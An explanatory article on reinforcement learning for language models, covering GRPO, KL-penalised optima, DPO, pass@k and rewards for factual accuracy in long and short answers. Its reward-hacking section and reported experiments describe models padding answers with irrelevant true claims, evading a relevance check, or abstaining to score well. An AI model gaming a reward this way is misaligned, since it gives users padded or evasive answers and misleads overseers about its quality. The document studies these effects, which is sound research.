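# Reinforcement learning for factual accuracy and text length in language models, compared with eliciting reasoning

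## How reinforcement learning changes what a language model writes

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system makes attempts, receives a numerical score for each, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training. By then the model has spent most of its training predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in documents that people wrote, and it has usually also been trained to imitate examples of good answers. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), reinforcement learning makes up for a limitation of imitation, which optimises the model one token at a time, whereas truthfulness, helpfulness and correctness are properties of a whole response. Imitation teaches these qualities only as far as the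 examples show them.

Developers can score a response on almost anything that a program or a judge can assess. Some reward a model for making fewer false claims, keeping to a given number of words or adopting a style. Others reward only a correct final answer to a problem in mathematics or programming. The model then reasons better, and many researchers describe this as eliciting an ability that it already had. Both uses rely on the same training method, and any comparison between them depends on how that method works.

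### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. This defines a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt, which researchers call the policy.

In each training step, the model generates several responses to a prompt, and a program or another model gives each response a numerical reward. The algorithm converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response scored than the others for the same prompt. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model generates the responses to the next prompts.

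Many of the experiments in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and measures each response against that prediction. GRPO drops the second model and uses the average reward of the group instead:

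advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?", the model samples four responses, and a checker scores each one 1 if the product is right and 0 otherwise.

| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.5) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 112 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 96 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 102 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

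The standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The update makes the two responses that reached 102 more likely and the other two less likely. If only one of the four had reached 102, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The one success would get an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

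In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a response receives the same advantage. If a response reached 102 through two errors that cancelled out, the update makes both errors more likely, along with the rest of the response. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute this credit assignment problem to sparse rewards, which arrive only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant in which a separate model, which must itself be trained, scores each reasoning step.

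### Groups that teach nothing

When all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean. The formula then divides zero by zero for each advantage, and by convention the result counts as zero. Such a prompt changes the model only through the penalty term described below.

Groups of responses often carry no signal because every response gets the same reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens when rewards are simply right or wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all G responses in a group are right or all are wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of four, that is 12.5% when the model succeeds half the time and 81% when it succeeds one time in twenty. They apply the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates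 for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. They find that 59% of groups of four would carry no signal, as would 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. In 64 attempts, the model had solved about 11% of the problems either every time or never, and the calculation counts groups for those problems as carrying no signal at any size.

Bay and Yearick also prove that the GRPO update on a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by a contrast between the correct and incorrect responses. For a given contrast, the update is largest when half the responses are correct. When the responses are all correct or all wrong, the update is zero. A popular remedy comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training system that samples more prompts than it needs and discards those that would produce no update. This fills each batch with usable prompts, but problems that the model never solves still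 contribute nothing.

### The KL penalty and the policy it leads to

Maximising reward and nothing else would ruin a language model. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all of its probability on the single best-scoring text, or on the few that tie for best. This would hold even if the reward were a perfect measure of quality. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The objective becomes:

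maximise: average reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets the price of departing from it. This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state in this form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a response, r its reward, π_ref the reference policy, π* the best policy, and Z the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of r/β. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between the trained policy and π*. That divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two policies are identical. Korbak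 and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 20% of its responses, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.5, the probability of each correct response is multiplied by e², about 7.4, and after rescaling the correct responses make up 65% of the total. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the share rises to 99.98%. The ratios among the correct responses don't change. If two methods of solution both lead to the right answer and one was three times as common as the other before training, it is still three times as common at the optimum. A response that had zero probability before training also has zero probability at the optimum.

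Training of this kind therefore reweights responses that the model can already produce. This rules out almost no responses, because a language model gives some tiny probability to practically every string of tokens. In training the reasoning model of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek set β to 0.001, which multiplies the weight of a correct response by e^1000 relative to an incorrect one. With β that small, the optimum would consist of correct answers even where the original model had almost no chance of giving one.

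Sampling sets a much tighter limit. DeepSeek drew 16 responses per question. A response with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly not be among them, and the update cannot directly favour a response that was not sampled. This limit can shift during training because all prompts share the same parameters. An update on one problem alters the responses to others, so a solution that was too rare to sample at the start may become likely enough to sample later. DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, which let the model drift further than a fixed reference would have allowed. The formula describes only the result of perfect optimisation on each prompt, not the training that leads to it.

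GRPO does not have exactly this optimum either. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that its penalty, as DeepSeek wrote it, behaves like the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. At a policy that further training would leave unchanged, GRPO still reweights the old probabilities, but it multiplies each by 1/(1 − x) instead of an exponential, where x is the response's expected advantage relative to the average, divided by β. A response with probability zero still stays at zero. For a question with two possible answers, and groups of two, the better answer ends with a probability of at least 1 − β. With DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, that is at least 96%, however rarely the model gave the answer before, provided that it gave it at all. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the success rate of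 GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards settles above that of the reference model.

### Where the reward comes from

The description so far applies whatever the reward measures. In practice, the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, a check against a known answer, or a measurement of the text itself.

A reward model is a language model adapted to give a single score to a whole response. To train one, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. They then train the model so that the difference between the two scores predicts the choice. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores one point higher than the other should be preferred in 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher in 88%. Only differences matter, so the scores have no natural zero. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's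 mean score from each score. A reward model can score responses to any sort of request, including those with no correct answer, but its scores are estimates of what people would prefer and can be wrong.

A program calculates a verifiable reward instead of estimating it. The program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. This method only works for prompts that come with a reference answer or tests.

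The remaining source of reward is a property of the text that a program can measure, such as its word count or the proportion of words in a given language. This reward does not depend on whether the response is correct or whether anyone likes it.

DeepSeek-R1 combined all of these. DeepSeek used rules to reward correct answers in mathematics, programming and logic. For general requests it used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the 66,000 preference pairs used to train the helpfulness model. Because an earlier version had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, DeepSeek also added the share of words in the target language to the reward. This made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

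Rewards for factual accuracy only partly fit this scheme. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO with a reward of 1 when a second language model finds no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The reward is binary, like a right-or-wrong check, but it covers everything the response asserts and depends on a model's judgement.

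### Training without fresh samples

In the loop described above, the model trains on responses it has just written, which researchers call on-policy training. Offline training instead uses a fixed set of responses written earlier. The best-known offline method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues.

DPO runs the formula for the optimum backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then one can also recover the reward from the policy:

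r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The constant Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The remaining expression uses the policy's own probabilities to predict which response people prefer. Training adjusts the policy until these predictions match the recorded preferences. For each pair, an update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the policy ranks the two in the wrong order. The method needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, so it is much simpler and takes much less compute.

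Fixed preference pairs record how some model wrote when the developers collected them. As training moves the policy away from that model, the policy may begin to make errors that no pair contains, and the data will not correct them. Pan and colleagues name this lack of adaptation as the main weakness of fixed preference pairs. The objective also depends only on the gap between the two responses in a pair, so it can improve while both become less likely and probability shifts to texts that are not in the data.

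### Reward hacking

A reward usually stands in for something harder to measure, and reward hacking means raising the reward without improving that thing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which distinguishes a proxy reward from the true one. They call a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward. Across all possible policies, an imperfect proxy meets this condition only if one of the two rewards is constant, and therefore the same for every policy.

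By that standard practically every usable reward is hackable, so the definition is a severe test of any particular training run. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition. A good proxy correlates with the true reward over the starting policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. This definition also suggests how hacking happens. In ordinary answers a confident tone may go along with being right, so a reward model that favours confidence scores them fairly accurately. Once training has pushed the policy to sound confident whether or not it is right, the correlation fails. The KL penalty partly guards against this by keeping the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate.

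DeepSeek did not use learned reward models to reward reasoning, because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had seen that longer use could lead to hacking. Checking answers by rule prevents much of this, but a model that guesses the right answer after a worthless argument still receives the full reward.

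### Chains of thought and pass@k

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. In DeepSeek's first experiment, with a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the instructions asked for reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the model used the tags, but not on the content of the reasoning. The reasoning still changed a great deal, because its tokens receive the same advantage as the answer that follows them, so the kinds of reasoning that tend to precede correct answers become more common. The model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

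Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled responses solves, to test whether a model has gained new solutions or only produces old ones more often. Accuracy on a single attempt cannot distinguish the two. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made pass@k the standard measure for programming. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

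To estimate pass@k, one draws at least k responses to a problem, counts the correct ones, and calculates the probability that k responses chosen at random from the sample include at least one correct response. If 2 of 10 responses are correct, pass@1 is 20%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten responses, and 56 of them include no correct response, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 responses right on each of two test problems. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@5 is 78%. If training makes it get the first problem right every time and the second never, its pass@1 rises to 50% but its pass@5 falls to 50%. The model is now right more often on a single attempt, but it solves fewer problems on average when given five. This is why researchers debating what reasoning training adds so often focus on pass@k at large values of k.

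The source of the reward may not separate the two uses of reinforcement learning, because preference scores can improve reasoning as well as change the manner of writing. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in several ways with no KL penalty (β = 0), holding the algorithm and the number of prompts fixed. Rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems raised its score on the MATH500 test from 71.6% to 79.8%. Training on ordinary chat requests, with a preference-based reward model that used no reference answers, raised it to 79.2%. The mathematics-trained model did much worse than the chat-trained one on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational quality, scoring 29.9% against 61.2%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already encode something about correctness and sound reasoning.

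The algorithm is the same whether the reward is based on word count, the accuracy of claims or whether the final answer matches a key, and at least one experiment found similar gains in reasoning from very different rewards. But a reward for accuracy or brevity applies to a specific property of the text, whereas a reward for the final answer doesn't specify what the text before it should be like. This leaves open whether training a model to be accurate or brief is the same kind of change as training it to reason.

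## Rewarding long answers for factual accuracy

A long answer to a factual question can contain dozens of statements, some right and some wrong, and there is seldom a reference answer to compare it with. To reward accuracy, developers need an automatic check fast enough to score thousands of responses during training. They must also decide what the check should measure, since people use "accurate" to mean several different things.

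A program cannot directly test whether a statement is true. It can test whether a body of evidence, such as Wikipedia or the results of a web search, supports the statement, but this doesn't always establish whether the statement is true. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) describe a response that lists *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye. Her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her, so the claim lacks support whether or not she appeared in it. In another of their examples, a passage in Wikipedia credits the film *Kick* with several awards for a debut director, while a table there lists only one, the correct number. A response that repeats the passage is wrong even though it has some support in Wikipedia.

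The usual test of a summary is whether it is faithful to its source, but a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. A statement can also be true and well supported but irrelevant to the user's question. Training improves whichever of these properties the reward measures, and it improves the others only if they are correlated with that property.

### From a response to a list of claims

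Most methods for scoring long answers break the response into short claims, search for evidence on each one, and use a language model to judge whether the evidence supports it. Min and colleagues established this approach with FActScore, which breaks responses into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They chose atomic facts over whole sentences because 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote mixed supported and unsupported information. A response's score is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not count against it.

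To test the measure, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators about $4 a biography to check every fact against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Scores were lower for less well-known people. They also fell towards the end of a biography, so a model trained to raise its score can do so by stopping sooner.

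The annotators could also mark a fact as irrelevant, which lowered the score. The automatic version of FActScore has no such label, so it counts an irrelevant but true fact as correct. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each fact is true. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score for each system, but were less reliable on individual facts. This is accurate enough to compare models over hundreds of biographies, where errors in opposite directions cancel. But in reinforcement learning, each update compares only a handful of responses to one prompt, and the model can learn to exploit any consistent bias in the check.

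SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the approach beyond biographies. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, drops claims that a language model labels irrelevant, and searches Google instead of Wikipedia. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracted opinions and trivialities such as "3.2 is a number", and that it produced four overlapping claims about a single museum. They also found that the relevance check sometimes removed claims worth verifying, and that the method was slow.

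Their own measure, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time, place and relation that identify it. Advice, opinion and fiction yield no claims. A language model reads each sentence with its neighbours so that it can replace "he" or "the company" with a name. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, and a language model judges the claim from up to ten results. Annotators preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgements. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the measure, with GPT-5 as the checking model, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) offers a faster version.

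Evidence can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. When Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 176 of them (55%) and contradicted only 9 (2.8%). For the other 135, the results were inconclusive, often because the claim was too vague, or because no result mentioned part of it or the connection between its parts. VeriScore counts these claims as unsupported, along with the contradicted ones. Researchers often call the share of unsupported claims the hallucination rate, but the search results were inconclusive for 94% of the unsupported claims in this sample.

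### Precision, recall and F1

Let T be the number of claims in a response and S the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is then S/T. As Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, point out, a model can exploit this measure by making only the one statement of which it is most confident. Recall would correct for this if one knew how many facts a good answer ought to contain. Since nobody does, SAFE and VeriScore use a fixed target, K:

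recall at K = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

F1@K is zero if the response has no supported claims. In VeriScore, K is the median number of claims in the tested models' responses to a given kind of prompt. K was 32 for one set of encyclopaedic questions and 11 for ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

A model could give three responses to the same question. The first makes one claim, which the evidence supports. The second makes ten claims, nine of them supported. The third makes forty claims, twenty of them supported.

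| Supported claims | Precision | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 of 40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The single-claim answer has the highest precision, but most readers would prefer the answer with nine good claims and one doubtful one, which F1@10 ranks highest. With K at 20, the response in which half the claims lack support scores highest. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and that longer is not always better. Huang and Chen use a variant of recall that counts every claim, supported or not, so a model can raise its recall with false claims, though these lower its precision.

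### Early training on factual scores

Researchers first used such checks mostly to train models offline. An exception is *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023). Its reward came from a textual entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The reward therefore measured faithfulness to the source article and required no reference summary. Roit and colleagues found that more consistent summaries could be less informative or copy more of the article's wording.

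*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) built preference pairs of long answers automatically. It sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them either with FActScore or by the model's own confidence, and trained the model with DPO to prefer the higher-scoring ones. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary training to follow instructions often made models state more falsehoods. They traced part of the problem to training examples containing facts the model did not know, which can teach it to state things without knowing whether they are true. To reduce this, they chose training examples more carefully and used DPO with preferences based on factual accuracy.

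### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance together

On-policy training, unlike offline training, requires checking every response as the model produces it. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found that existing reasoning models made more unsupported claims than their non-reasoning counterparts, and used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on-policy. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response, so checking four responses to each of about 4,000 prompts one after another would have taken some 22 days. The researchers sent all the sentences of a response to the claim extractor at once, ran the web searches simultaneously and verified the claims in batches, using eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 graphics processors. This cut the time to under five seconds per response, or about 22 hours in total.

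Their reward adds three terms:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

A response that does not separate its reasoning from its answer in the required format gets −1 instead. The extra 1 in the precision term, S/(T + 1), avoids division by zero when an answer makes no claims. It also lowers the score of very short answers, because an answer whose only claim is supported earns 0.5 instead of 1.

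The detail term, λ × log(1 + S), pays for additional supported claims at a diminishing rate. Going from 9 supported claims to 19 adds as much reward as going from 19 to 39. For the three responses above, the precision and detail terms together give these scores:

| Supported claims | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 20 of 40 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

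The answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores highest in every column, even without the detail term. The answer with twenty supported claims out of forty would score higher only if λ exceeded about 0.45.

The reward includes a relevance term because a model can score well on the other two terms without answering the question. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law, so precision and detail were both high. To prevent this, a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model and decides which is better overall. With μ at 0.1, winning the comparison adds as much to the reward as a ten-percentage-point increase in precision. Doubling the number of supported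 claims from 10 to 20 adds less than 0.01 to the detail term when λ is 0.01.

### What each term did in training

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the model with different combinations of these terms and tested each version on six sets of questions. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer above the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
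|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main result is a hallucination rate 23.1 percentage points lower, with 23% more supported claims. This result comes from the run with precision and relevance, where λ was zero, so the detail term had no effect. That run halved the number of unsupported claims in an average answer.

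The gain in detail is about 20%, slightly smaller than reported, because the original model's results on the six question sets average 24.1 supported claims, not the reported 23.5. The number barely changed on two of the sets but rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory, a collection of especially hard questions. The trained model's answers on Factory were also more accurate, but the judge slightly preferred the original model's, giving the trained model a win rate of 47.1%.

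Rewarding precision alone made the answers more detailed, with supported claims rising from 23.5 to 30.0, but it lowered the win rate. The extra 1 in the denominator may have contributed to the added detail, since an answer with 90% precision scores 0.82 if it makes ten claims and 0.88 if it makes forty. The version with the detail term added had the highest precision and the most supported claims but the lowest win rate, because the model padded its answers with general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question.

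The same paper compares this with DPO, an offline method. Both methods started from a model trained to imitate its own most accurate responses, which raised precision to 55.9% but reduced supported claims to 17.5. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues then sampled ten responses to each prompt for DPO and paired the two with the largest difference in precision, provided that their lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Without this limit, DPO tended to teach the model to write shorter responses, because the more accurate response was usually the shorter one. DPO reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as GRPO with rewards for precision and relevance, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

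This comparison overstates the benefit of on-policy training, because the DPO pairs were chosen without considering relevance. It is fairer to compare DPO with the GRPO run that rewarded only precision, which had a win rate of 43.5%. By that comparison, on-policy training accounts for about a third of the gap in win rate between DPO and the main model, and the relevance term for the rest.

The reward applies only to the answer, but the reasoning before it changed as well. The answer and the reasoning both grew much longer early in training and then levelled off. A language model classified much of the reasoning as synthesis, summarising, defining and comparing. Reasoning about mathematics and programming relies more on calculation, backtracking and checking one's own work.

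To guard against a model that only learns to score well with its judge, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different language models in training and testing, both to check claims and to compare answers. However, both stages used VeriScore as the method for checking claims, and no human verified the results.

### Rewarding the absence of contradiction

Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) is the all-or-nothing reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Before training, Chen, Asai and colleagues collect up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages, and the language model Qwen3-32B compares them with the whole response rather than with a list of its claims. The reward is 1 if Qwen3-32B finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

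This standard is looser than support because claims that the documents don't address don't lower the score, but stricter because a single contradicted claim reduces the score to 0. The response with one supported claim therefore scores 1. The response with nine supported claims out of ten scores 1 if the documents don't address the tenth, and 0 if they contradict it. The response with twenty supported claims out of forty also scores 1 if the documents contradict none of the other twenty.

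In Song and colleagues' annotations, search results contradicted 9 of the 144 unsupported claims, or about 6%, which gives a rough idea of how often such a claim would be contradicted. If each unsupported claim independently carried that risk, an answer with one would escape contradiction 94% of the time and an answer with twenty about 28% of the time. Binary RAR therefore discourages long strings of doubtful claims, even though it accepts any individual claim that the documents do not address.

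This reward is the same for short and long answers that contain no errors, so it does not directly favor terse answers, even though a model can always avoid contradiction by saying very little. Chen, Asai and colleagues show theoretically that the method lowers the probability of responses with errors and preserves the distribution of those without. This follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which leaves the ratio between the probabilities of two responses unchanged if they get the same reward.

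The average answer may still get shorter. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers to a prompt are short and error-free, 10% are long and error-free, and 60% are long and contain an error. If training removes all the answers with errors, 75% of the remaining answers are short and 25% are long. The share of long answers falls from 70% to 25%, even though the ratio of short to long error-free answers is still three to one.

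Something similar happened when Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which already reasoned before answering. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims the model dropped were wrong or unsupported.

With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, and its conversational quality fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. According to the formula, the relative probabilities of error-free responses at the optimum should be the same for any β above zero, so the failure must arise during training. A likely reason is that all prompts share the same parameters. If short responses to many prompts often avoid contradiction, the updates can make the model brief on all prompts, and a weak penalty does little to prevent this.

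### How Binary RAR compares with other rewards

The following results are for Qwen3-8B. The long-answer column shows the average share of unsupported claims on two sets of prompts, and the short-answer column shows the average share of wrong answers on two sets of questions. AlpacaEval 2 measures conversational quality with a length-corrected win rate. The last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming, including AlpacaEval.

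| Training | Long answers: unsupported claims | Short answers: wrong | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% | 61.6 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% | 61.2 |
| RL, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% | 60.6 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% | 59.6 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% | 62.2 |

DPO did little harm but removed only a modest share of the errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the limited gain to its fixed training data, which came from the original model and contained mistakes even in the preferred responses. Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. In one of their examples, correcting a factual error raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1.

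On long answers, the VeriScore reward came within 3.1 percentage points of Binary RAR, and nearly all of the difference came from the biographies. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps, instead of the usual 2,000, to limit the damage to other abilities. Even so, its AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points, against 0.8 for Binary RAR. The drop agrees with what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found when they rewarded precision alone on a different model. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR's advantage on long answers was wider, at 37.7% against 46.9%. Binary RAR had a slight side effect on that model, where its average over the ten tests fell from 58.7 to 58.2.

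Padding accounts for much of the difference between a precision reward and Binary RAR. If nine of an answer's ten claims are supported, adding ten safe and obvious ones raises its precision from 90% to 95%, so a precision reward favors the longer answer. Under Binary RAR the extra claims gain nothing, because they cannot make up for a contradiction, and an answer without a contradiction already gets the full reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the VeriScore reward led the model to make fewer or more generic claims.

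The researchers also tested whether part of the design would give the same benefit. Rewarding the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict led the model to write correct but less relevant statements. A binary version of VeriScore, which gave a reward of 1 for any score of at least 0.5, was still sensitive to the style of the answer. Replacing the 0-or-1 verdict on the whole response with a rating from 0 to 10 let the model exploit the checker's bias toward certain styles. The advantage therefore seems to come from judging the whole response and giving no partial credit.

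Because the reward gives no partial credit, an answer with one contradicted claim scores the same as an answer with twenty, and the model gets no reward for removing nineteen of them. If only 5% of a model's responses to a prompt are free of contradictions, about two thirds of groups of eight will contain no such response, and those groups will provide no training signal for GRPO. The reward also depends heavily on the retrieved documents, because an invented detail isn't penalized if none of them covers it.

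### Short answers under the same reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues also used Binary RAR for short questions, giving a reward of 1 to a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, which asks for facts about people, places and works of varying fame, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

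Most of this came from abstention. The trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of those in GPQA, and it tended to decline questions it would have got wrong. Of the questions it did answer, the share it got right rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA and by 11.5 points, to 60.9%, on GPQA. Correct answers as a share of all questions fell slightly, from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA.

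Training made the model answer less often, but it could still produce the answers that it withheld. When the instructions required an answer to every question, it did slightly better than before training, scoring 20.6% against 20.2% on PopQA and 48.8% against 48.2% on GPQA. The reward does not limit abstention, because "I don't know" always earns the maximum and an attempt may not. Only the KL penalty keeps the model answering questions that it would usually get right. Other reward designs set an explicit confidence threshold for answering by giving an abstention a lower reward than a correct answer.

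### A checklist of what the model already knows

Binary RAR doesn't reward recall, so it doesn't need to estimate it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the fixed target K with a list of facts for each question. Its method, KLCF, does all its searching before training begins. The original model writes eight responses to each question, and a program extracts their claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, form a checklist of facts the model can state. Supported and refuted claims are also used to train a small truthfulness model, which then estimates whether a claim is reliable without looking anything up.

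During reinforcement learning, a program marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the response, contradicted by it or missing from it. Recall is the share of all items that are consistent, and precision is the share of the items addressed by the response that are consistent. The truthfulness score is the average estimate for all the claims in the response, including those not on the checklist. Suppose a response is consistent with six of ten checklist items, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is 0.60 and its precision is 0.86. If its average truthfulness is 0.80, the weights that worked best (a quarter each for recall and precision, and half for truthfulness) give a factual reward of 0.76. The full reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

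The checklist and the truthfulness model each compensate for a weakness in the other. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with only the checklist, recall rose on all three benchmarks that measure it, but precision fell. Training with only the truthfulness model raised the FActScore result from 46.8% to 69.6%, but recall on one set of questions based on Wikipedia dropped from 0.661 to 0.369. Training with both gave a FActScore result of 61.2% and slightly better recall than the original model.

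A simpler reward does nearly as well. Li and colleagues also started from a version of the model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and compared KLCF with rewards based on FActScore. These are the results on LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers, with the win rate again measured against the starting model:

| Reward | Precision | Recall at 64 | F1@64 | Win rate |
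|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.760 | 0.403 | 0.507 | – |
| FActScore | 0.780 | 0.406 | 0.504 | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 0.757 | 0.652 | 0.685 | 70.3% |
| KLCF | 0.783 | 0.668 | 0.692 | 79.3% |

Adding a reward for the number of claims, without a checklist, produced most of the improvement in F1 over the FActScore reward. On the harder Factory questions, this approach scored slightly higher than KLCF, with an F1 of 0.247 against 0.242.

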